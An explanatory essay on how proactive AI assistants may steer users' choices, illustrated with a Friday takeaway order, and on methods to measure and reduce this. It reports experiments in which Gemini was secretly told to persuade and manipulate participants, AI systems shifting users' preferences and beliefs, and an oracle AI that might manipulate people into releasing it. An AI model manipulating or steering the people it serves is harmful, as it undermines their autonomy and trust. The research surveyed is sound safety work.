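The developer can also wait until Sunday and ask whether the user still thinks Friday's dinner was a good choice. Her answer can't show what caused the choice, because she may be glad of a curry the assistant talked her into or regret one she already wanted. But her answer is more useful when combined with withheld trials.

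Suppose that over 100 Fridays when the assistant withholds the prepared order, she orders 40 times and regrets 4 of those orders. Over 100 Fridays when it offers the prepared order, she orders 70 times and regrets 14. If the offer only adds orders and doesn't change how she feels about the rest, it led to 30 extra orders and 10 extra regrets. She therefore regrets one in three of the orders the assistant caused, compared with one in ten of those she would have placed anyway.

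A user's later endorsement of her choice is weak evidence in the cases where she was influenced most, because the assistant may also have changed the standards by which she judges the choice. In the conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed, some people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement still held them and expressed no regret. Those conversations also got more positive ratings than average, while conversations in which people regretted their actions got far fewer.

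Both groups had chosen to talk to Claude about the outcome, but many people who regret a message never go back to the assistant that wrote it. To find out how many users regret a message, a developer has to ask all of them, including those who seem content.

### When logs alone are enough

Experiments cost money and annoy some users, so developers will hope to find the answer in the logs they already have. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows when this is possible. The goal is to estimate what the outcome would have been for a person with features $x$ if the system had issued some other forecast $\hat y$.

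Logs generally aren't enough to show whether a forecast caused the intent it predicted, because most systems always give the same forecast for the same features. For example, an assistant might forecast takeaway and show an order button whenever the user has had a long day at work. The log then contains no long days without the button, so even with more of the same data, the developer can't tell whether the user orders because she is tired or because she saw the button.

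They identify three exceptions, all of which require the system to have recorded its forecasts:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, so that similar evenings sometimes get different ones. Randomness in the decision to act on the forecast works as well, and withheld trials supply exactly that.
- The forecasting model is more complicated than the person's own behaviour. Suppose her behaviour is $y = \alpha x + \beta \hat y$ and the forecast is $\hat y = \gamma x^2 + \xi x$. Then $y = (\alpha + \beta\xi)x + \beta\gamma x^2$, and the developer, who knows $\gamma$, can work out the forecast's influence $\beta$ from the curved part. If $\gamma$ is zero, her own tendency and the forecast's influence are impossible to separate.
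- The forecasts fall into distinct categories while everything else about the person varies smoothly. If the assistant acts only above 50%, the developer can compare evenings with forecasts of 49% and 51%. These should be nearly alike, so a jump in her order rate probably comes from the prepared order.

Every exception but randomness depends on an assumption that you can't check from the log. The calculation with the curve fails if her own tendency is curved too. The comparison at the threshold applies only to evenings near it, unless the forecast has the same effect on every evening. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang also assume that forecasts change the outcome but not the features used in later forecasts. An assistant that uses last month's orders as a feature violates that assumption as soon as a habit forms.

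Sometimes outside events provide the missing variation. When the author George Saunders appeared on a television show, many people visited the Amazon page for his new book, and some clicked on his earlier books beside it. But the show may have made viewers curious about all his work, so they might have found the older books anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts therefore looked for products whose traffic jumped while the number of people going directly to the recommended product stayed level. In those cases, the recommendation probably caused the additional clicks. They found more than 4,000 such products in nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people and used them to calculate their figure of 75%. Comparable events will be much harder to find in a record of one person's dinners.

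### Simulated users and manipulation benchmarks

Developers can also test an assistant on a simulated user before anyone uses it. They can run the same evening twice, once with the prepared order and once without it, and compare the outcomes, which is impossible with a person. This measures exactly what the forecast caused in the simulation, but the result applies to people only if the simulated user responds as they do. Some simulated users follow fixed rules and can't be persuaded, while others give in because their instructions tell them to.

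Manipulation benchmarks mostly score what a model writes. MACHIAVELLI, for example, looks for deception, manipulation and power-seeking, and DarkBench looks for patterns such as sycophancy and tactics to keep people using a product. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) object that such benchmarks can't observe whether manipulation succeeds, because that depends on a person changing their mind. An intent forecast could also pass these benchmarks easily. "Your usual curry?" contains no threats, flattery or false claims, even if it changes how often the user orders curry.

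Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured wording and effect separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

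For some participants, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies to these people contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% when it had only the secret goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but their effects didn't differ significantly from each other, despite the difference in manipulative wording. On supplements, however, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's views than the other version or the cards did.

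The experiments recorded people's views beforehand and assigned them to groups at random, so they measure how much the conversations changed those views, and they come closer than most studies to measuring whether conversations caused intent. They are a limited guide to assistants for two reasons. The control group also read one-sided cards, so the results show how much more a conversation changed views than the cards did, not its total effect. The model was also trying to persuade people rather than predict them. It used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so a simulation can misrepresent the assistant as well as the user.

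### Studies of real conversations

Conversations people have on their own are more realistic than any experiment, and there are far more of them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models screened and rated the conversations, so the researchers could work from summaries without reading users' messages. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

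The ratings covered three risks: that Claude would distort a user's picture of reality, that a user would hand over value judgements to it, and that a user would hand over actions that depended on their values. Severe cases of each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

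The third risk is the closest to a prepared action. Typically, a user asked what to say to a partner or an employer, Claude wrote the whole message, and the user accepted it unchanged. But most of these users had asked for that, and some had presumably decided what they wanted to say and needed only the words. The log looks the same for them as for someone who didn't know what to say until they read the draft.

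For this reason, the researchers say they measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They found signs of actual disempowerment in far fewer conversations, 0.048% for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These figures are probably underestimates, because they depend on what the user said in the same conversation, and the researchers couldn't follow users across conversations.

The study is therefore good evidence of where to look for steering, but it doesn't measure whether Claude caused the user's intent. Anthropic gives the example of a user who sends a confrontational message as Claude drafted it, an action "they might not have taken on their own". To find out how often users wouldn't have sent such a message on their own, someone would have to withhold the draft from a random share of users and see what they sent.

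## Training and design changes that reduce steering

Developers can use withheld trials to train an assistant as well as to test it. If they grade the model only on forecasts that the assistant withheld, the model can't improve a forecast's grade by using that forecast to steer the user. Other remedies change how developers define success in training, or how the assistant offers help.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody saw

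The idea is close to one that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed for a much more dangerous system: a superintelligent AI that can only answer questions, but might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. Their *counterfactual oracle* usually earns nothing for an answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores it. The reward is

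$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. The best answer is then the expected value of $F$ when nobody reads the answer, and the wording of the answer can't affect that value. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, with the reward coming only from the copy in which the answer goes unread.

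For the takeaway user, the 40% forecast scores better than the 70% forecast on withheld Fridays, so training now favours the accurate one. The second stable forecast also disappears. An assistant that starts at 55% prepares orders at first, but she orders on only 40% of the withheld Fridays, so its forecast falls below the 50% threshold and it stops preparing them.

The drawback is that forecasts can look wrong whenever the assistant acts on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction became public, the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, where the set-up implies a typical miss of about 4.4 even for a perfectly trained network. A developer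 who judges an assistant by its ordinary logs may be tempted to "correct" this error, which would restore the incentive to steer.

Labels also become scarce. If the assistant withholds its action on one Friday in ten, each user supplies about five labels a year and goes without help on those evenings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the AI plans with. This spares real users, but the model then has to predict correctly what they would do without help.

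Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the second answer can influence the outcome used to score the first. An assistant could easily make this mistake. If its morning briefing mentions Friday's curry and it then withholds the six o'clock order, her choice that evening doesn't show what she would have chosen unaided.

Scoring on withheld trials does not undo habits that have already formed. If a year of prepared orders has raised the user's unprompted rate to 60%, the assistant correctly forecasts 60% and keeps preparing the orders that maintain the habit. The incentive to steer can also return if training credits this month's actions with next month's scores. Raising the user's unprompted rate from 60% to 80% would improve the best possible score on withheld Fridays from 0.24 to 0.16. The counterfactual oracle avoids this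 incentive because its episode ends after each answer, whereas an assistant serves the same user every week. The assistant's developer would have to score each forecast separately and avoid choosing between versions by their long-run accuracy.

The system may also have a separate component that decides when to prepare an order. If the developer trains that component on whether users accept the orders, it can keep steering them even when the forecasts are honest.

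### Reweighting the logs

A developer can use more of the data by weighting each logged occasion. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) uses *inverse propensity scoring*, which divides each outcome by the probability of the action the system took (recommending the item or not recommending it). Occasions on which the system took an unlikely action count for more, because they stand in for similar occasions on which it took the other action.

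Suppose the assistant prepares an order more often after long workdays, when the user is also more likely to want one. The log covers 100 long days and 100 ordinary days.

| | Long days | Ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant prepares an order | 90% | 20% |
| Days without a prepared order | 10 | 80 |
| Takeaways she ordered on those days | 6 | 16 |
| Weight of each such day | 10 | 1.25 |
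| Weighted takeaways | 60 | 20 |

She seems to order on 22 of 90 unprompted days (24%) without weights, and 80 of 200 (40%) with them. The developer would have seen the 40% rate if the assistant had never prepared anything in that period. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) puts the same kind of weight into the training loss, so a model can learn directly from the corrected data.

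The ten quiet long days now count as a hundred, so one unusual evening among them moves the estimate by five points. If the assistant always prepares an order after a long day, there are no quiet long days to reweight. The developer also needs the right probabilities. If the developer believed the assistant had an 80% chance of preparing an order after a long day when the chance was 90%, the estimate would fall from 40% to 25%. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) says that how to evaluate these probabilities in complex settings is an open problem, and *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) notes that researchers can judge them only indirectly, by whether recommendations improve.

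Developers can avoid much of this trouble by randomising whether the assistant acts and recording the probability each time. The choice to act or stay silent is easy to log, even though nobody can list every message the assistant might have written. Reweighting still describes the user as she is now, so it leaves old habits in place for the same reason that scoring on withheld trials does.

### Penalising changes in preferences

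To deal with habits, a developer has to assign some value to changes in the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to do this before anyone uses a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose to infer each user's changing preferences, then simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender.

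To decide which changes in a user's preferences are acceptable, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they roughly trust, rather than trying to define good changes, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, which they use as a stand-in for having no recommender. They measure a departure by how much the items the user chose would have appealed to her if her preferences had followed a safe shift. The penalised objective adds this appeal, calculated for both safe shifts, to ordinary engagement.

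They tested the method on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by shifting them toward those tastes. These results come from runs in which training and evaluation had access to the true simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
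| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by drawing users to one region of taste, where they chose items they would not have valued before. The penalty largely prevented this but also reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as a slight loss, though a company might not consider it slight. The penalised recommender's high values in the last two columns are partly to be expected, because it was trained on exactly those quantities.

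When the researchers replaced the true users with their learned model, the ranking stayed the same, but the model's scores for the dangerous recommender were too favourable. For the unpenalised version trained in simulation, it estimated a total across the three measures of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. A developer could therefore use the model to find which of two recommenders was worse, but couldn't rely on it to measure how bad either one was.

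The method also needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. In the simulation, the estimates were robust to a moderately wrong choice model. The error could be more basic in the takeaway case, because with a choice model that ignores effort, the method will infer a new preference for curry when a user taps on it only because she is tired. The penalty would also apply if an assistant's recipes taught her to enjoy cooking, since that change departs from both safe shifts.

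### Giving no credit for changed wants

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the reward for changing people but do not penalise the change. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. Their main example is a user's preferences.

Picture a causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. There are two routes from the prepared order to an acceptance:

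- prepared order → less work for the user → acceptance
- prepared order → user wants curry → acceptance

Ordinary training rewards an assistant both for satisfying the user's wants and for changing them into wants that are easier to satisfy. A *path-specific objective* removes the reward for changing them. It calculates the reward as if the user's wants had developed the way they would have under some default action, such as silence.

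Suppose that, without the assistant's influence, a user would want curry on 40% of Fridays and Thai food on 50%. If the assistant prepares curry, the chance that she wants curry rises to 70%. If it prepares Thai food, the chance that she wants Thai food rises to 55%. Assuming she accepts a meal whenever she wants it, ordinary training favours curry, 70% to 55%. The path-specific objective uses the percentages from before the assistant intervened, so it favours Thai food, 50% to 40%.

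The assistant can still respond when a user's tastes change for reasons other than its own influence. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but finds a person blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long way round, though it will use the short path if the person falls in. Similarly, an assistant would cater to a curry habit that a flatmate started, but would have no reason to start one itself.

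They also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, using it to select which recommenders to copy. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues had instead kept moving recommenders between groups of readers, so that a recommender wouldn't benefit from the changes it caused. In the new test, this slowed drift at first but later increased it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

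The drift continued under every method because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if side effects are mostly harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. Friday dinners may not meet this condition, because an assistant with no incentive to change the user could still prepare the same curry every week based on a correct forecast, and she could get used to it.

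Measurement is also a problem. Over a single step, a developer could estimate the user's undisturbed wants from withheld trials. Over many steps, experiments alone can't separate the two routes, because nobody can observe a user who has received a year of prepared orders but still has the wants of someone who has received none. The developer also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

### Which preferences to serve when they change

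All these objectives require deciding which version of the user the assistant should please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to decide, using small invented examples in which the AI can influence what a person wants.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | It can pay to change her now so that she is easier to please later |
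| Final reward | The user's at the end | Any influence is fine if she ends up pleased |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | It can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The user she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, if her wants develop as they would have without the AI | Often only inaction qualifies |
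| Myopic reward | The user's at the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and influence can still pay |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could arise | Often only inaction qualifies |

Optimizing for a user's initial reward can still lead an AI to change the user for the worse, even though it seems safe because it ignores any later change in what the user wants. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial wish encourages him to become one, and so changes him into someone who is unhappy with the result.

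ParetoUD, the strictest proposal, allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if it did nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would make some versions more satisfied without making others less satisfied. Refunding the user $300 would pass easily. Suggesting a prepared curry might not, if the version of her who wants to cook more would prefer no suggestion. When nothing passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

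Limiting how far ahead the AI plans reduces some kinds of influence but can also hide harm. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less worthwhile. For example, if turning a man into a conspiracy theorist loses the AI 100 points at first and gains it 100 per step afterwards, its total becomes positive only at the third step. But clickbait wins the next click and loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead will count that loss.

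These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues are fairly hopeful about finding acceptable compromises, since people manage to help each other without a theory of this. As a modest compromise, a takeaway assistant might use one of the cautious objectives for what it starts on its own and a looser one for what the user has asked for.

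### Asking before showing

Designers can change the interaction without a model of the user's preferences. The simplest change is to have the assistant ask what the user wants before showing a forecast. The answer records the user's intent and gives the assistant something better to act on than a guess.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a side effect in an experiment where 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a group dinner. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling a lock installation two weeks away when the deadline was one week.

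People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing each plan, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for the others, and accepted more plans unchanged (60% compared with 46%), including faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). Some of this gap may reflect better plans, since the choices of taste in the other group's plans were random. The clearest sign of lowered scrutiny comes from within the group that answered questions. They pointed out 37% of mistakes in parts of the decision the assistant hadn't asked about, but only 23% of mistakes in parts it had.

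When an assistant asks a user which dish she wants, she may be less likely to notice that the order exceeds her budget. A developer could show her stated limits beside the basket, or have the assistant ask some time before the order appears. Zheng and colleagues didn't test either change, and research on the question-behaviour effect suggests that asking about dinner can itself prompt a user to order a takeaway.

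### Waiting until the user has begun

If suggestions do most harm while someone is still working out what to say, an assistant could wait until she has started writing. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and Cornell University, comes close to this. In the study, 16 employees of a large software company used an editor in which they could create AI "partners", such as one that looks for weak evidence. The writers decided beforehand what each partner was for and when it should step in. A partner could respond to a pause, a finished sentence or a selected passage.

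When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag with its name appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. The writer saw the suggestion only if she clicked the tag. The suggestion was a question, and the partner changed the document only if she then asked it to.

Over a week, the partners intervened 1,100 times. Writers ignored 58% of the tags, only read the suggestion for 20%, and asked the partner to write or revise text for 22%. They ignored 64% of the tags that followed a pause but only 35% of those that followed a selection, probably because writers often pause to think.

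The fading tag seems the most promising part of the design, because a writer who ignores it never sees the idea. With ordinary predictive text, she has usually read a suggestion by the time she rejects it. A takeaway assistant might similarly show a small "dinner ideas" icon instead of a picture of the curry, though even the icon would remind the user of dinner.

Phrasing suggestions as questions is less convincing as protection. Participants said it left them in control, but a question can still contain a suggestion. The system asked how one writer might bring in a top tennis player's training, and offered Rafael Nadal's drills as an example. Another participant said of a connection a partner had proposed, "it became like a kind of my idea". A third pointed out that a question with no content can be useless to someone who doesn't know what she has missed.

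The study had no comparison group, and Zhang and colleagues make no causal claims. They acknowledge that the partners may still have shaped what writers noticed and which directions they took. To find out whether waiting reduces steering, researchers would have to assign the timing at random and compare the resulting texts with texts people wrote alone.

### Offering distinct options and limiting how far the assistant goes

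Instead of preparing one meal, an assistant could offer a curry, a recipe for the vegetables in the fridge and a reminder for later, all equally easy to accept. Three curries from three restaurants wouldn't give the user the same range of choices. Each option could also come with one benefit and one drawback, as in Zheng and colleagues' questions. But a short menu can still crowd out whatever it omits, as the icons on the new-tab page did, and it takes longer to read than a single suggestion. No one has tested whether varied menus from proactive assistants bring people closer to the choices they would make unaided.

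The developer can also limit how far the assistant acts without asking. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) gives a typical rule, "Always ask before purchases over $50", and notes that users often prefer to confirm actions but differ in how much initiative they want. In the study by Oh and colleagues, participants' trust fell sharply after an assistant went further or less far than they preferred just once, even though its work was correct. Their trust didn't necessarily recover when the assistant returned to the level they preferred.

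A spending limit protects against expensive mistakes better than against habits. A $15 curry never triggers the $50 rule, but one every Friday comes to $780 a year. A rule meant to reduce steering would also depend on how often the assistant has started the same purchase, and whether the user had any plan to buy before the assistant acted. Such a rule, which also needs testing, might let the assistant place an order the user has described, but only suggest one that the assistant thought of.

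### Users who want fewer questions, or want to be steered

Many people will find frequent questions from an assistant tiresome. *ProAgent* (2025) reports that some of the 20 participants in its trial found rival assistants less useful because those assistants often asked whether they needed help instead of giving them the information. An assistant that asks about everything also loses most of the benefit of being proactive.

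The objection is a good reason to ask selectively. If a train is late, the assistant can say so without asking anything. If the user has ordered the same lunch for years, since before she had an assistant, a question adds little. Questions are most useful when she hasn't decided what she wants and the assistant is about to settle it for her. Scoring on withheld trials and reweighting logs require no questions, although the withheld trials leave her without the assistant's help on some evenings.

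Some users also want an assistant to change them. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper opens with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. A penalty on every change in her preferences would hinder the steering she asked for. The right comparison for her is with the goal she set, because she wants to escape her unaided behaviour. An assistant that lets users state such goals can also tell a lapse from a preference, which it couldn't do from a log of Friday orders.

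Later, Alice tells the assistant to forget the diet and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but obeying at once would make the promise of little use on the evenings she made it for. Her change of mind could also be the result of steering, because an assistant that has learned to maximise her eventual satisfaction may have talked her out of her worries in the meantime.

Alice could decide in advance how she may change her mind. For instance, she could allow small exceptions immediately but require a day's wait before cancelling the goal. The assistant would also have to avoid arguing for cancellation. No one has tested this arrangement yet, and some users would surely resent the wait, but they would have chosen it themselves and could choose a shorter one.
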